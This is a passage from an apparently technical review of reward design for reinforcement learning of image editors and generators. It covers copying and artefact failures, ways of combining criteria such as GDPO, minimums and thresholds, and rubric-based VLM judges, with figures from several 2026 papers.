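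The team blames the early collapse in the spread of the rewards, and some independent evidence suggests that spread matters. *VibeEdit* (2026), which trains an editor to follow marks drawn on the picture, compared ways of choosing training requests. Training on requests whose candidate edits received widely varying rewards led to a score of 79.9, compared with 79.3 for random requests and 76.6 for requests with little variation. This shows that an editor learns less when the rewards are nearly equal, but not why the editor would drift away from the source in particular. The spread should also shrink when an editor starts copying the source or gets everything right.

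The scoring prompt may explain the direction of the drift. Its general part doesn't require the rest of the picture to stay the same. If the instruction were to make a car red, a judge that followed the prompt exactly could give full marks to a red car on a redrawn street, so the problem is at least partly a missing criterion. A larger judge may still deduct points for the street because it is better at recognizing what an edit is supposed to be. In that case, the judge's size and the missing criterion both contributed to the drift.

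Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift directly in *CoCoEdit*. They marked the area to be edited in each benchmark picture and compared the remaining pixels with the source, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike. Training FLUX.1 Kontext with UniWorld Edit-R1 raised its average VLM score from 6.29 to 7.11 but lowered PSNR outside the edited area from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels, which corresponds to more than three times the squared pixel error. The editor's average rank among human raters also worsened, from 2.1 to 2.6.

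In the UniWorld team's study, by contrast, people preferred the trained FLUX editor to the original. The questions may help explain the difference, since the team asked people to compare instruction alignment and image quality, not preservation. PSNR also penalises correct changes outside the marked area, but the human ranking suggests that some of the lost similarity mattered.

Wu and colleagues added a reward for similarity outside the marked area and penalised large changes there during training. They warn that consistency constraints alone tend to make an editor conservative, so for low-reward edits they added a term that pushes the marked area away from the source. Their version of FLUX.1 Kontext reached a VLM score of 6.94 and a PSNR of 25.3, with an average human rank of 1.6. It kept most of UniWorld Edit-R1's gain in VLM score and preserved the source better than the original editor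 did. *VibeEdit* compared reward components and also found that rewards for edit quality and for preservation outside the edit complement each other.

### Black silhouettes and merged bodies

Text-to-image training has no source picture to copy, but a model can still learn to produce poor images that earn a high reward. For example, when Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with instruction following as the only reward, it learned to draw the black shadows mentioned earlier for short prompts that only named objects, but it behaved as expected on long, detailed prompts.

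The difference between prompts suggests how this happened. A silhouette fails most of the requirements of a detailed prompt, such as one for a weathered green bench in evening light. If the prompt only names a bench, a recognisable black outline satisfies it, and even a perfect judge of instruction following might have to agree. The reward lacked a criterion for image quality, and changing the weight on the existing criterion could not have supplied one. Zhao and colleagues say that their gated reward, which includes quality, effectively reduced the problem. They don't report benchmark scores for the failed run or how many prompts it affected, so it's unclear how often this happens.

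In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied such failures systematically. They trained the generator Janus-Pro separately on three rewards: HPS, a model of human preferences; Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present; and a fine-tuned VLM that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS and Grounding DINO. HPS alone led to oversaturated colours, and that run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO alone and the VLM alone led to simpler pictures centred on the objects. All four runs produced structural artefacts such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

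The combined reward made training steadier but did not remove the artefacts. On WISE, a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the 7-billion-parameter generator scored 0.547 for realism before training. Training with HPS alone lowered this to 0.475 and with Grounding DINO alone to 0.517, while training with both raised it to 0.570. For the 1-billion-parameter generator, every reward raised the realism score, even though people could see the artefacts. The small generator's pictures were poor before training, so training may have improved them in other ways.

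To find out why the artefacts survived, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with artefacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. It is built to detect objects, and a bent tennis racket is still a tennis racket, so a reward based on it lacks a criterion for realism. HPS is supposed to predict which image people prefer, so its near-random choices are prediction errors. Adding the two rewards can't fix either problem, whatever the weights, because neither reward reliably penalises the artefacts.

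Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for the missing quality. They used about 200 labelled images to refine a prompt asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of a "no" as the reward. This judge scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the combined reward raised the larger generator's realism score from 0.570 to 0.647 and left its prompt-match score almost unchanged, at 0.478. The aesthetic score fell from 0.676 to 0.588, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color.

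## How else can several criteria be combined?

A criterion added to fill a gap in a reward also needs a weight, and poorly chosen weights can teach the editor to copy its input, whatever the criteria are. Wu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen-Image-Edit for CoCoEdit. With weights of 0.5 each for the VLM's score and for pixel similarity outside the edited area, similarity rose quickly, the editing score fell sharply, and the editor eventually stopped making edits. Training was more stable with weights of 0.8 for the VLM's score and 0.2 for pixel similarity. Wu and colleagues explain that pixel similarity responds to small differences that the VLM misses, which gives it a larger effective weight.

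This example uses an invented group of four edits to show what would change if the criteria were combined in some way other than a fixed sum. The last column gives each edit's advantage within the group.

| Edit | Execution | Consistency | Equal-weight sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | +1.27 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −1.50 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.35 |

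Training on this sum would encourage the copy and slightly discourage B, which did half of what the user asked.

### Normalising each criterion separately

For two criteria, the separate normalisation in GDPO, by Liu and colleagues, gives edit i this advantage before the batch step:

Aᵢ = w_e · (eᵢ − mean(e)) / std(e) + w_c · (cᵢ − mean(c)) / std(c)

In the invented group, the two standard deviations are similar (0.25 and 0.29), so the results change little. With equal weights and after rescaling to match the table, the copy's advantage falls from +0.35 to +0.05, and B's rises from −0.12 to −0.04.

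Normalising each criterion separately can also remove a useful preference. Suppose half of a group are copies that score 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, and the other half are good edits that score 0.9 on both. An equal-weight average favours the good edits, 0.9 to 0.5. Separate normalisation treats the 0.1 gap in consistency as equal to the 0.9 gap in execution, so a good edit gets +1 for execution and −1 for consistency, and a copy gets the reverse. With equal weights, these values cancel out and the group provides no training signal.

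One of Liu and colleagues' examples has the same problem. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. The totals are all 1, so ordinary GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero and learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they add up to zero unless the rewards have different weights. The weights therefore still have to be chosen, and in cases like this one they alone determine the result.

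The evidence from language models is fairly good. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Without any division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format. *APE* (2026), which trains a system that rewrites prompts for image generation and editing, uses GDPO when a VLM scores several points separately.

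In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested separate normalisation on an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext. In their method, ARRO, a VLM lists the requested changes missing from each edit and the unrequested changes it contains. A language model merges the lists for the whole group, and the VLM then checks every edit against the merged list. Each edit gets two rewards, one equal to minus the number of missing changes and the other to minus the number of unrequested ones. The table gives the trained editors' average scores over four benchmarks, graded by EditScore from 0 to 10.

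| Rewards used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 5.21 |
| Both counts, added and then normalised | 4.35 |
| Missing changes only | 4.09 |
| Unrequested changes only | about 0 |
| Both counts, normalised separately | 5.88 |
| EditScore's execution and consistency scores, normalised separately | 3.78 |

Normalising the counts separately improved the result by 1.53 points, which turned a harmful reward into a useful one. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the count with the larger variance dominates when the two are added. The run with added counts ended close to the run that counted only missing changes, so missing changes may have been the dominant count.

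The last row shows that normalisation isn't enough by itself. That editor was trained on two of EditScore's own scores, which should have favoured it when EditScore graded the results, but it did worse than the untrained editor. People preferred ARRO's edits to this editor's in 61% of judgments and this editor's in 23%. Building ARRO's counts without merging the lists lowered its score to 4.96.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded the editor only for avoiding unrequested changes, it learned to produce noise. An accurate judge would have scored noise badly, because it preserves nothing of the original picture, and the best strategy would have been to copy the input. So the VLM must not have counted destroying the picture as an unrequested change, and no combination rule can correct that by itself. The second reward helped because noise doesn't carry out any instruction.

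All these figures come from Chen and colleagues' own tests. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much results vary between training runs, and they don't report a human comparison of added and separately normalised counts.

### Several edits in a row

Consistency is harder to maintain when a user makes several requests, because each edit starts from the previous result. If each step keeps 97% of what it should and the losses compound, only 91% remains after three steps, even though each step looks nearly perfect. On EdiVal-Bench, a benchmark for sequences of edits, FLUX.1 Kontext's consistency score falls from 95.3 after one edit to 92.2 after two and 90.2 after three.

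Huang and colleagues designed MT-EditFlow for this setting. They measure consistency by comparing the latest picture with the user's original, leaving out the regions that the instructions were meant to change. A comparison with the previous picture would miss the accumulated loss. They combine this with the averaged execution score in two ways. Fusion at the reward level adds the raw scores:

R = λ_IF · r_IF + λ_CC · r_CC

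IF stands for instruction following, which is execution, and CC for content consistency. Fusion at the advantage level first turns each score into its own advantage within the group:

A = λ_IF · A_IF + λ_CC · A_CC

This is GDPO's separate normalisation without the batch step. Every edit in the sequence, and every denoising step within each edit, then gets the same advantage. So if the first edit spoils something the third depends on, training discourages the first edit as well, but it also discourages any good edits in the same sequence.

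Fusion at the advantage level earned higher rewards in training and on held-out requests, and its lead grew during training. Huang and colleagues support this only with reward curves and give no benchmark scores for the other version, so it is unclear how much users would benefit.

They still had to choose the weights. With λ_IF fixed at 1, raising λ_CC improved consistency but held back execution, and a λ_CC of 0.3 gave the best balance. The full method raised FLUX.1 Kontext's execution score after three edits from 16.6 to 22.9 and its consistency score from 90.2 to 90.6. The benchmark's overall score, which matches the geometric mean of the two, rose from 38.7 to 45.6. Nearly all of that gain came from execution, and the method only slightly reduced the consistency lost over the three edits.

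### Learning only from edits in a consistent order

*ThinkRL-Edit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some trade-offs between criteria by discarding the edits that involve them. Its editor handles requests that need reasoning, such as showing what an object will look like later. A VLM scores each edit for reasoning, consistency and quality. The program then sorts the group of edits on all three criteria and keeps only those that can be ranked so that each edit is better than the one below it on every criterion. Li and colleagues call this unbiased chain preference grouping. It is meant to prevent an unchanged picture from being rewarded for a high total score that comes from its consistency.

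In the invented group, A is better than B on both criteria, and B is better than C. The copy has the best consistency and the worst execution, so it conflicts with all three and the program removes it. The program then averages the criterion scores of each remaining edit, which gives 0.60 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.30 for C. The usual calculation turns these averages into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

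The final step is still an equal-weight average, but the weights matter much less. Any positive weights would put A first and C last, because A is better on every criterion. Changing the weights could only change how far B is from A and C.

This method loses information. The copy no longer gets a positive advantage, but it gets no negative one either, so the editor doesn't learn from the group to avoid copying. Small errors by the judge can also have large effects. Suppose one edit scores 0.9 for execution and 0.80 for consistency, and another scores 0.5 and 0.85. Most users would presumably prefer the first, but a 0.05 difference in consistency, which may be noise, keeps the two out of the same chain.

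Li and colleagues don't give a rule for ties or for choosing between chains of equal length, so part of the decision depends on how those cases are handled. How many edits the method discards depends on how the criteria are related. In the groups of 128 that they use, if two criteria were unrelated and had no ties, the longest consistent chain would contain only about 19 edits on average, and a third criterion would shorten it further. If every gain in execution came with a loss of consistency, no two edits could be kept together and the group would provide no training signal.

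The paper compares chain grouping with a weighted average only once, on the reasoning benchmark KRIS-Bench. Chain grouping scored higher on instruction following (71.2 versus 68.0 out of 100) and quality (97.1 versus 96.5), but lower on consistency (77.5 versus 78.8). This would be expected if the weighted average had rewarded consistency too much. However, this is a single ablation from the paper that proposes the method, and giving instruction following a larger weight in the average might have had the same effect.

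### Minimums, products and thresholds

The minimum and the geometric mean, which VIEScore uses for grading, can also serve as rewards, here min(e, c) and √(e · c). In a threshold rule, the general form of Liu and colleagues' gate for correct answers, the second criterion counts only if the first reaches t:

R = w_e · e + w_c · c if e ≥ t, and w_e · e otherwise

The next table gives the advantages for the invented group, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.5.

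| Edit | Sum | Separate normalisation | Consistent order | Geometric mean | Minimum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.27 | +1.41 | +1.22 | +1.19 | +1.17 | +1.25 |
| B | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.53 | +0.65 | +0.60 |
| C | −1.50 | −1.42 | −1.22 | −0.22 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Copy | +0.35 | +0.05 | Left out | −1.50 | −1.43 | −1.36 |

The last three rules put the copy at the bottom. The gated reward of Zhao and colleagues, a smoother version of the threshold, would do the same. The minimum and the geometric mean can also select compromises that no weighted sum can. In the earlier example, the damaged half-done edit has a minimum of 0.4, while the copy and the full redraw both have 0.

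Taking the minimum of the two scores requires no weights, but it assumes that the two scales are comparable. A 0.5 for execution counts the same as a 0.5 for consistency, so the wording of the rubric determines the balance between the criteria, as weights otherwise would. If the judge's instructions make a high consistency score easy to get, execution will nearly always be the lower score and consistency will rarely affect the reward. Improving the higher score also has no effect on the reward, so an edit with scores of 0.5 and 1 gets the same reward as one with 0.5 and 0.5.

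The geometric mean gives some credit for both execution and consistency, and its weighted form, e^w · c^(1−w), uses the weights as exponents. With equal exponents, an edit scoring 0.5 for execution and 0.8 for consistency beats one scoring 0.7 and 0.5. With exponents of 0.7 for execution and 0.3 for consistency, the second edit wins. An unchanged copy gets zero in both cases, so the exponents affect only the ranking of real edits.

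Thresholds are more abrupt. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.6 would remove B's credit for consistency and change its advantage from +0.60 to −0.06. A judge's error of 0.1 near the threshold could do the same. Math answers that are either right or wrong don't have this problem, but image scores are graded, so the training team has to decide how much of an edit is enough.

MT-EditFlow's strict reward was in effect the minimum of the yes-or-no scores for each step, and it gave the editor too few successes to learn from. A minimum of graded scores would distinguish better between failures, but it would still give no signal when every edit in a group scores zero on at least one criterion.

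Wu and colleagues' two penalties for the regions inside and outside the marked area put thresholds in the training loss instead of the reward. If d_out is the difference from the source outside the area, and d_in the difference inside it, the penalties are

L_out = max(0, d_out − τ⁺)

L_in = max(0, τ⁻ − d_in)

The first term is zero as long as changes outside the area stay below τ⁺, so small differences are not penalised. The second term is zero once the change inside the area is larger than τ⁻. The loss multiplies the first term by the edit's normalised reward r and the second by 1 − r, so the first applies mainly to successful edits and the second mainly to poor ones.

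With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, adding these penalties improved the editing score and made training faster. Qwen-Image-Edit's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.75, about the same as with UniWorld Edit-R1. PSNR outside the edited area rose from 19.5 to 22.3 decibels, whereas with UniWorld Edit-R1 it fell to 18.4. But the design has two reward weights, two thresholds and two penalty strengths, and it needs a mask for every training image. Wu and colleagues also adapt τ⁻ to the type of edit, because changing a color and replacing an object alter very different amounts of the picture.

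### Five scores and a pull toward a reference model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeAgent-MMGenEdit*, train an editor as part of a system that searches the web for facts and pictures before drawing. A typical task is to update the figures in an infographic. They score five qualities separately because a single overall score can hide a severe error behind strengths elsewhere. Each is an expected score over the tokens 0 to 9, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The reward is

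R = 0.25 · instruction + 0.35 · text + 0.10 · preservation + 0.15 · aesthetics + 0.15 · relative quality

Relative quality compares the edit with a high-quality example. Scoring the criteria separately may well help the judge notice an error, but the error can still have little effect on the fixed sum. An edit that preserves nothing but is otherwise perfect gets 0.90, while an unchanged copy with full marks for preservation and aesthetics and zero for the rest gets only 0.25. These weights therefore protect against copying much better than against over-editing.

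Zhang and colleagues normalise the total within each group and train with DiffusionNFT. They also pull the editor toward a frozen reference, which is the same editor after supervised training and before reinforcement learning. The pull acts on the editor's predictions, but the paper doesn't give its exact form or strength. A common form adds the penalty λ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² to the loss, where v_ref is the reference model's predicted velocity. If m is the best prediction without the penalty, and β is 1 as in UniWorld Edit-R1, the best prediction with it is

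v_θ = (m + λ · v_ref) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the prediction moves one eleventh of the way back to the reference. If the reward pushes the prediction by the same amount δ in every round, and the older copy of the editor is replaced each time, the distance from the reference eventually levels off at δ/λ, or ten times one round's push. The penalty can therefore stop a slow drift into copying before it goes far, as long as the reference model is a competent editor. It limits improvement just as much, because it penalizes good and bad changes alike. Choosing λ means deciding how far to trust the reward, but it doesn't determine how to balance the criteria.

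On the editing half of Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, graded by GPT-5.5, reinforcement learning raised the system's weighted score from 46.2 to 50.0 out of 100. Content preservation improved most, from 60.4 to 70.2, although it had the smallest weight in the reward. Accuracy of factual text, the measure closest to the most heavily weighted criterion, rose from 31.9 to 37.0. Preservation may have been easier to improve, or its scores may have varied more within groups. The pull toward the reference could also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues compare the editor before and after reinforcement learning, but they don't test the five-part reward against a single score or remove the pull, so their results don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

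## Should the rubric and its weights be written for each instruction?

Zhang and colleagues gave the largest weight to written text, which makes sense for an editor that updates infographics. A general-purpose editor also gets requests that involve no text, and its requests vary greatly in how much of the picture should change. Several research teams therefore have a model write the criteria, in most cases separately for each request.

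### A restyled photograph and a corrected letter

Suppose one user asks an editor to turn a street photograph into a watercolour, and another asks it to correct a shop sign that reads BAKARY. The first edit should change almost every pixel and the second only one letter. Short rubrics for the two requests might look like this:

| Request | Criterion | Full marks require | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
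| Watercolour | Style | Brushwork and soft edges everywhere, including the sky | 0.5 |
| | Scene | The same people and buildings in the same places | 0.3 |
| | Finish | Readable faces and no leftover photographic patches | 0.2 |
| Sign | Spelling | The sign reads BAKERY | 0.4 |
| | Lettering | The new E matches the other letters in font, size and wear | 0.2 |
| | Everything else | No visible change outside that letter | 0.4 |

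Suppose instead that a judge uses the same two criteria for both requests and treats any change to the source as a loss of consistency.

| Result | Execution | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full watercolour | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Photograph under a pale wash | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Right letter in a slightly wrong font, street untouched | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Perfect letter, neighbouring shopfront redrawn | 1.0 | 0.5 |

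Most users would presumably prefer the full watercolour to the pale wash, and the untouched street to the redrawn shopfront. A weighted sum produces the first ranking only if the weight on execution is above 0.67 and the second only if it is below 0.56, so no single weight produces both. Zhao and colleagues' gate ranks the watercolours correctly (0.58 to 0.48) but scores the redrawn shopfront above the untouched street (0.80 to 0.60).

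Rewording the criterion can solve this problem without changing the weights. If the judge counts only changes that the instruction doesn't call for, both watercolours might score 0.9 for consistency. Any positive weight on execution then ranks the full watercolour first, and a weight of 0.5 works for both requests. Zhao and colleagues' prompt does this with general exceptions, and the UniWorld team adds requirements for each type of edit. Criteria written for each request are more specific still, and they can be used with or without new weights for each request.

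### Weighted dimensions

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge choose both the criteria and the weights. The judge receives the source image, the instruction and two edits. It writes three to five dimensions with weights that add up to 1, scores both edits from 0 to 4 on each dimension, and prefers the edit with the higher weighted sum. In one example, the instruction was to turn a picture of a toy airplane into a classroom poster with four lines of text. The judge put 40% of the weight on the text, 30% on the poster style and 30% on preserving the airplane.

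The judge learned this procedure from rubrics and scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for pairs of edits. Kan and colleagues told Gemini which edit people preferred, and discarded any rubric whose weighted totals ranked the other edit higher. This filter is a weak test of the weights, because any weights give the right answer when one edit is better on every dimension.

Kan and colleagues also grouped the dimensions in these rubrics by meaning and averaged their weights. The table shows nine of the 13 groups.

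| What the dimension covers | Share of all dimensions | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction in general | 8.9% | 39.6% |
| Adding, removing or replacing an object | 7.7% | 36.4% |
| Editing text | 5.5% | 35.9% |
| Changing the style | 4.0% | 35.5% |
| Preserving the subject | 5.8% | 33.5% |
| Image quality and artefacts | 13.1% | 31.8% |
| Preserving the source | 20.9% | 31.4% |
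| Blending the edit into the scene | 9.6% | 27.7% |
| Realism | 6.4% | 26.2% |

The rubrics have 3.2 dimensions on average, so equal weights would be about 31% each. The averages are not far from that, which suggests that the rubrics adapt mainly through the choice of dimensions. (Averages can hide large differences between individual instructions.)

Weights like these can still favour copying the source image. A rubric for removing an object might use the average weights for the object edit, source preservation and image quality, which add up to 99.6%. An unchanged photograph would get nothing for the object edit but could get full marks for the other two, or 63% of the total. An edit that scores 3 out of 4 for the removal and 2 out of 4 for each of the other two would get 59%. Kan and colleagues test their method only as a judge and do not train an editor with it, so it is unknown whether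 an editor would learn to copy.

Their reinforcement stage trains the judge's scoring but not its rubric writing. The judge receives Gemini's rubric and earns a reward for reproducing the gap between the two edits on each dimension:

R = Σ wᵢ · bᵢ · φᵢ, where bᵢ = 1 − |Δᵢ − Δᵢ*| / 8

Δᵢ is the judge's score for the first edit minus its score for the second, and Δᵢ* is the same difference in Gemini's scores. The factor φᵢ is 1 if the two differences have the same sign, 0.6 if only one of them is zero, and 0.1 if they have opposite signs. If Gemini gives the edits 4 and 2 and the judge gives them 2 and 3, then φᵢ is 0.1 and b is 0.625, so the dimension contributes only 0.0625 of its weight. Kan and colleagues keep the rubric fixed because they can't compare scores on different dimensions, so this stage never penalises the judge for choosing poor weights.

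### Yes-or-no checklists

In Verifier Edit-R1, the method in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, a VLM reads the source image and the instruction and writes a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions: three or four about the requested change, three or four about what should stay the same, and two or three about image quality. The VLM's prompt includes four examples from a pool of 60 that experts wrote.

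The published example rubric, for restyling a picture as anime, has nine questions. Only one is about the anime style, while five are about preserving things such as the character's face, clothes and pose, and three are about quality. An unchanged copy of a good photograph would fail only the style question, so an unweighted average would give it 8/9, or 0.89.

The judge therefore gives a final score from 0 to 10 after considering how hard each failure would be to repair, rather than averaging its answers. It ignores questions that conflict with the instruction. In effect, it chooses the weights as it reasons, without writing them down. For example, one editor gave a garage a Chinese style but also changed the two cars in it. The edit passed eight of ten questions, and the judge gave it a 7, reasoning that the instruction was mainly about style.

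The scoring prompt also contains a fixed rule that an edit nearly identical to the source gets 0. This rule prevents the anime checklist from rewarding a copy, but it could also give 0 to a perfect edit of the bakery sign, which changes only one letter. According to the prompt, the rule is for cases where no edit took place, so a careful judge would still reward the corrected letter, but a judge that missed the correction would score the edit 0.

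In *DDA-Thinker*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use separate checklists for each training request but give every question equal weight. They train a planner, a VLM that turns the user's request into detailed instructions for a frozen editor. Gemini-3-Pro writes two checklists in advance for each request, one for the edited image and one for the plan, with up to six questions each. Each reward is the share of questions on one checklist that a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, answers with a yes.

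Gemini-3-Pro also receives a description of the correct result when it writes the checklists. The description matters because Yang and colleagues study requests that need reasoning, such as showing a glass of water after someone has added oil and let it settle. In this example, the description specifies that the oil should float in a separate layer.

### One verdict, or a count of faults

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses no numerical weights. It starts with a small set of edit pairs with known human preferences. For each pair, a VLM writes five candidate rubrics that explain the preference. A second call checks whether each rubric leads to the right choice, and the program revises or discards those that fail. About 87% pass at the first attempt. A language model then merges the surviving rubrics into one. As few as 100 pairs are enough to build this final rubric.

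Training uses one merged rubric for all editing requests, although the paper describes its rubrics as specific to each prompt. For each request, the editor produces two edits, and a frozen judge uses the rubric to pick the better one. The winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −0.1, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. The judge also balances the criteria implicitly, without outputting the weights.

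Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rubrics Fail* for counting faults instead of merits. They study virtual try-on, in which an editor puts a garment from one picture on a person in another. Fabric can hang in different ways, so many results can be correct, and the ideal picture is hard to describe in advance. Possible errors, such as a wrong sleeve length or a changed face, are easier to list.

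Implicit Error Counting has five fixed criteria: garment transfer, garment color and pattern, realism, lighting, and preservation of the person and background. For each criterion, the judge counts the errors internally, penalizes severe ones more, and returns a score from 0 to 1. The reward is the unweighted average of the five scores. The judge chooses the penalties, but errors such as the wrong type of garment should bring a criterion's score close to zero.

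Ikezogwo and colleagues first had the judge list the errors it found in a picture and label each as minor or major, and a program added up fixed penalties. This made training unstable, because the judge could list no errors for one picture and 17 for a nearly identical one. Having the judge count errors internally made the scores steadier, but nobody can then check how it arrived at a score.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Who sets the weights | How they are combined |
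|---|---|---|---|
| *RubricRM* | The judge, for each input | The judge | Weighted sum |
| Verifier Edit-R1 | A separate VLM, for each request | The judge, implicitly | Overall score after a checklist |
| *DDA-Thinker* | Gemini-3-Pro, for each request | The researchers, all equal | Share of questions passed |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | A VLM, once for all editing requests | The judge, implicitly | One choice between two edits |
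| Implicit Error Counting | The researchers, once for try-on | The judge, through penalties; criteria count equally | Average of five scores |

### Are the judges more accurate?

Written criteria raised judges' agreement with people in nearly every published comparison. Three of the comparisons below use the editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which has 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | Test | Without written criteria | With them |
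|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained by Kan and colleagues | MMRB2 | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained by Kan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues' benchmark | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Seed-1.5-VL, with Verifier Edit-R1's questions | Internal | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | MMRB2 | 59.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | MMRB2 | 77.4% | 79.2% |

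The first two rows compare versions that Kan and colleagues trained on the same preference pairs, with and without rubrics. The later reinforcement stage raised the version with rubrics to 75.4% and 85.6%. The exception was a smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge, which scored higher on Luo and colleagues' benchmark when it learned only from the preferences (85.4%) than when it learned from rubrics (83.3%).

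Some of these gains are no larger than the differences between test setups. Without a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.4% on MMRB2 in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* but 74.9% in Kan and colleagues' tests. That 2.5-point difference is larger than the 1.8 points the rubric added.

The comparisons also don't show that the criteria must be specific to each request. Most of them used a judge with no written criteria as the alternative, and the single merged rubric in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* helped too. The closest test is in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, where a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 68.3% when its training data came from VIEScore's fixed prompts and 75.4% when it came from questions written for each request. But the second dataset was also filtered to keep only the most accurate reasoning, so the questions may account for only part of the gain.

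Some evidence also suggests that much of each rubric is generic. Kan and colleagues' rubrics for the same editing instruction had a similarity score of 0.800. The score fell to 0.651 between rubrics for different instructions of the same type, and only slightly further, to 0.612, between rubrics for different types of edit.

### Do they train better editors?

The cleanest comparison on an editor is in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with three judges, each with and without the rubric. The first number in each cell is the overall GEdit-Bench score, and the second is the ImgEdit score.

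| Judge | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.63 / 4.37 | 7.66 / 4.38 |
| GPT-5 | 7.65 / 4.38 | 7.72 / 4.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.79 / 4.39 | 7.85 / 4.43 |

The rubric helped in all six comparisons, but by at most 0.07 on a 10-point scale and 0.04 on a 5-point scale. The paper reports no repeated training runs. The original editor scored 7.54 and 4.35, so most of the improvement came from having a VLM choose between two edits, with or without a rubric. Even that improvement is uncertain on GEdit-Bench, because the paper names GPT-5 as the grader but its score for the original editor matches the one in papers that used GPT-4.1.

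The best result is almost identical to the 7.84 and 4.42 that the same editor reached with Zhao and colleagues' gated reward, which uses two fixed criteria and an 8-billion-parameter judge. A smaller judge with a fixed rubric and a good combination rule can apparently do as well as a much larger judge with a more detailed rubric.

Verifier Edit-R1 raised FLUX.1 Kontext's overall score on GEdit-Bench from 5.77 to 6.24. When people compared the trained editor with the original, its win rate was 23.2 percentage points higher than its loss rate, though *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* doesn't give the number of participants or pictures. UniWorld Edit-R1 raised the same editor's score by more (0.74) without a checklist for each request, but the two methods also use different judges and training algorithms.

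Verifier Edit-R1 gained only 0.05 on the stronger Qwen-Image-Edit, from 7.45 to 7.50. Semantic consistency rose from 4.01 to 4.62 for motion edits but fell from 9.00 to 8.69 for text edits. FLUX.1 Kontext improved on text edits under the same rule against near-copies, from 5.14 to 6.44, so the rule may not explain the fall, though it could penalise small corrections to text.

*DDA-Thinker* provides stronger evidence for checklists, although it concerns a planner. The table shows the share of tasks solved on RISE-Bench, a benchmark of edits that require reasoning. All results use the same frozen editor.

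| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No planner | 19.4% |
| Planner after supervised training | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement with overall scores | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement with checklists written without the ideal result | 38.1% |
| Both checklist rewards added together | 37.5% |
| Full method | 40.0% |

The category scores fit a test of 360 tasks, on which the full method would have solved about 11 more tasks than training with overall scores and seven more than training without a description of the ideal result. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so these differences could partly be due to chance. How the rewards were combined mattered about as much as the checklists. The full method trains on the image reward and the plan reward in separate groups instead of adding them together.

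Rubrics written for each prompt did worst in virtual try-on. Ikezogwo and colleagues trained an editor with three rewards and counted the errors in its pictures, weighted by severity, so a lower score is better.

| Reward | Reference garment laid flat | Reference garment worn by someone |
|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric written for each prompt | 5.60 | 5.53 |
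| Implicit Error Counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

For garments worn by someone, training with the per-prompt rubric left the editor slightly worse than before. This may be because the model wrote the rubric without a description of a good result. Yang and colleagues' checklists also worked less well without one. A measure that counts errors may also favour a reward that counts errors, and Implicit Error Counting beat a plain overall score by only a small margin. In a check on 25 samples, the error count matched people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the other two scoring methods. This supports the measure but doesn't show that people prefer the trained editor's pictures.

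### More calls and missing criteria

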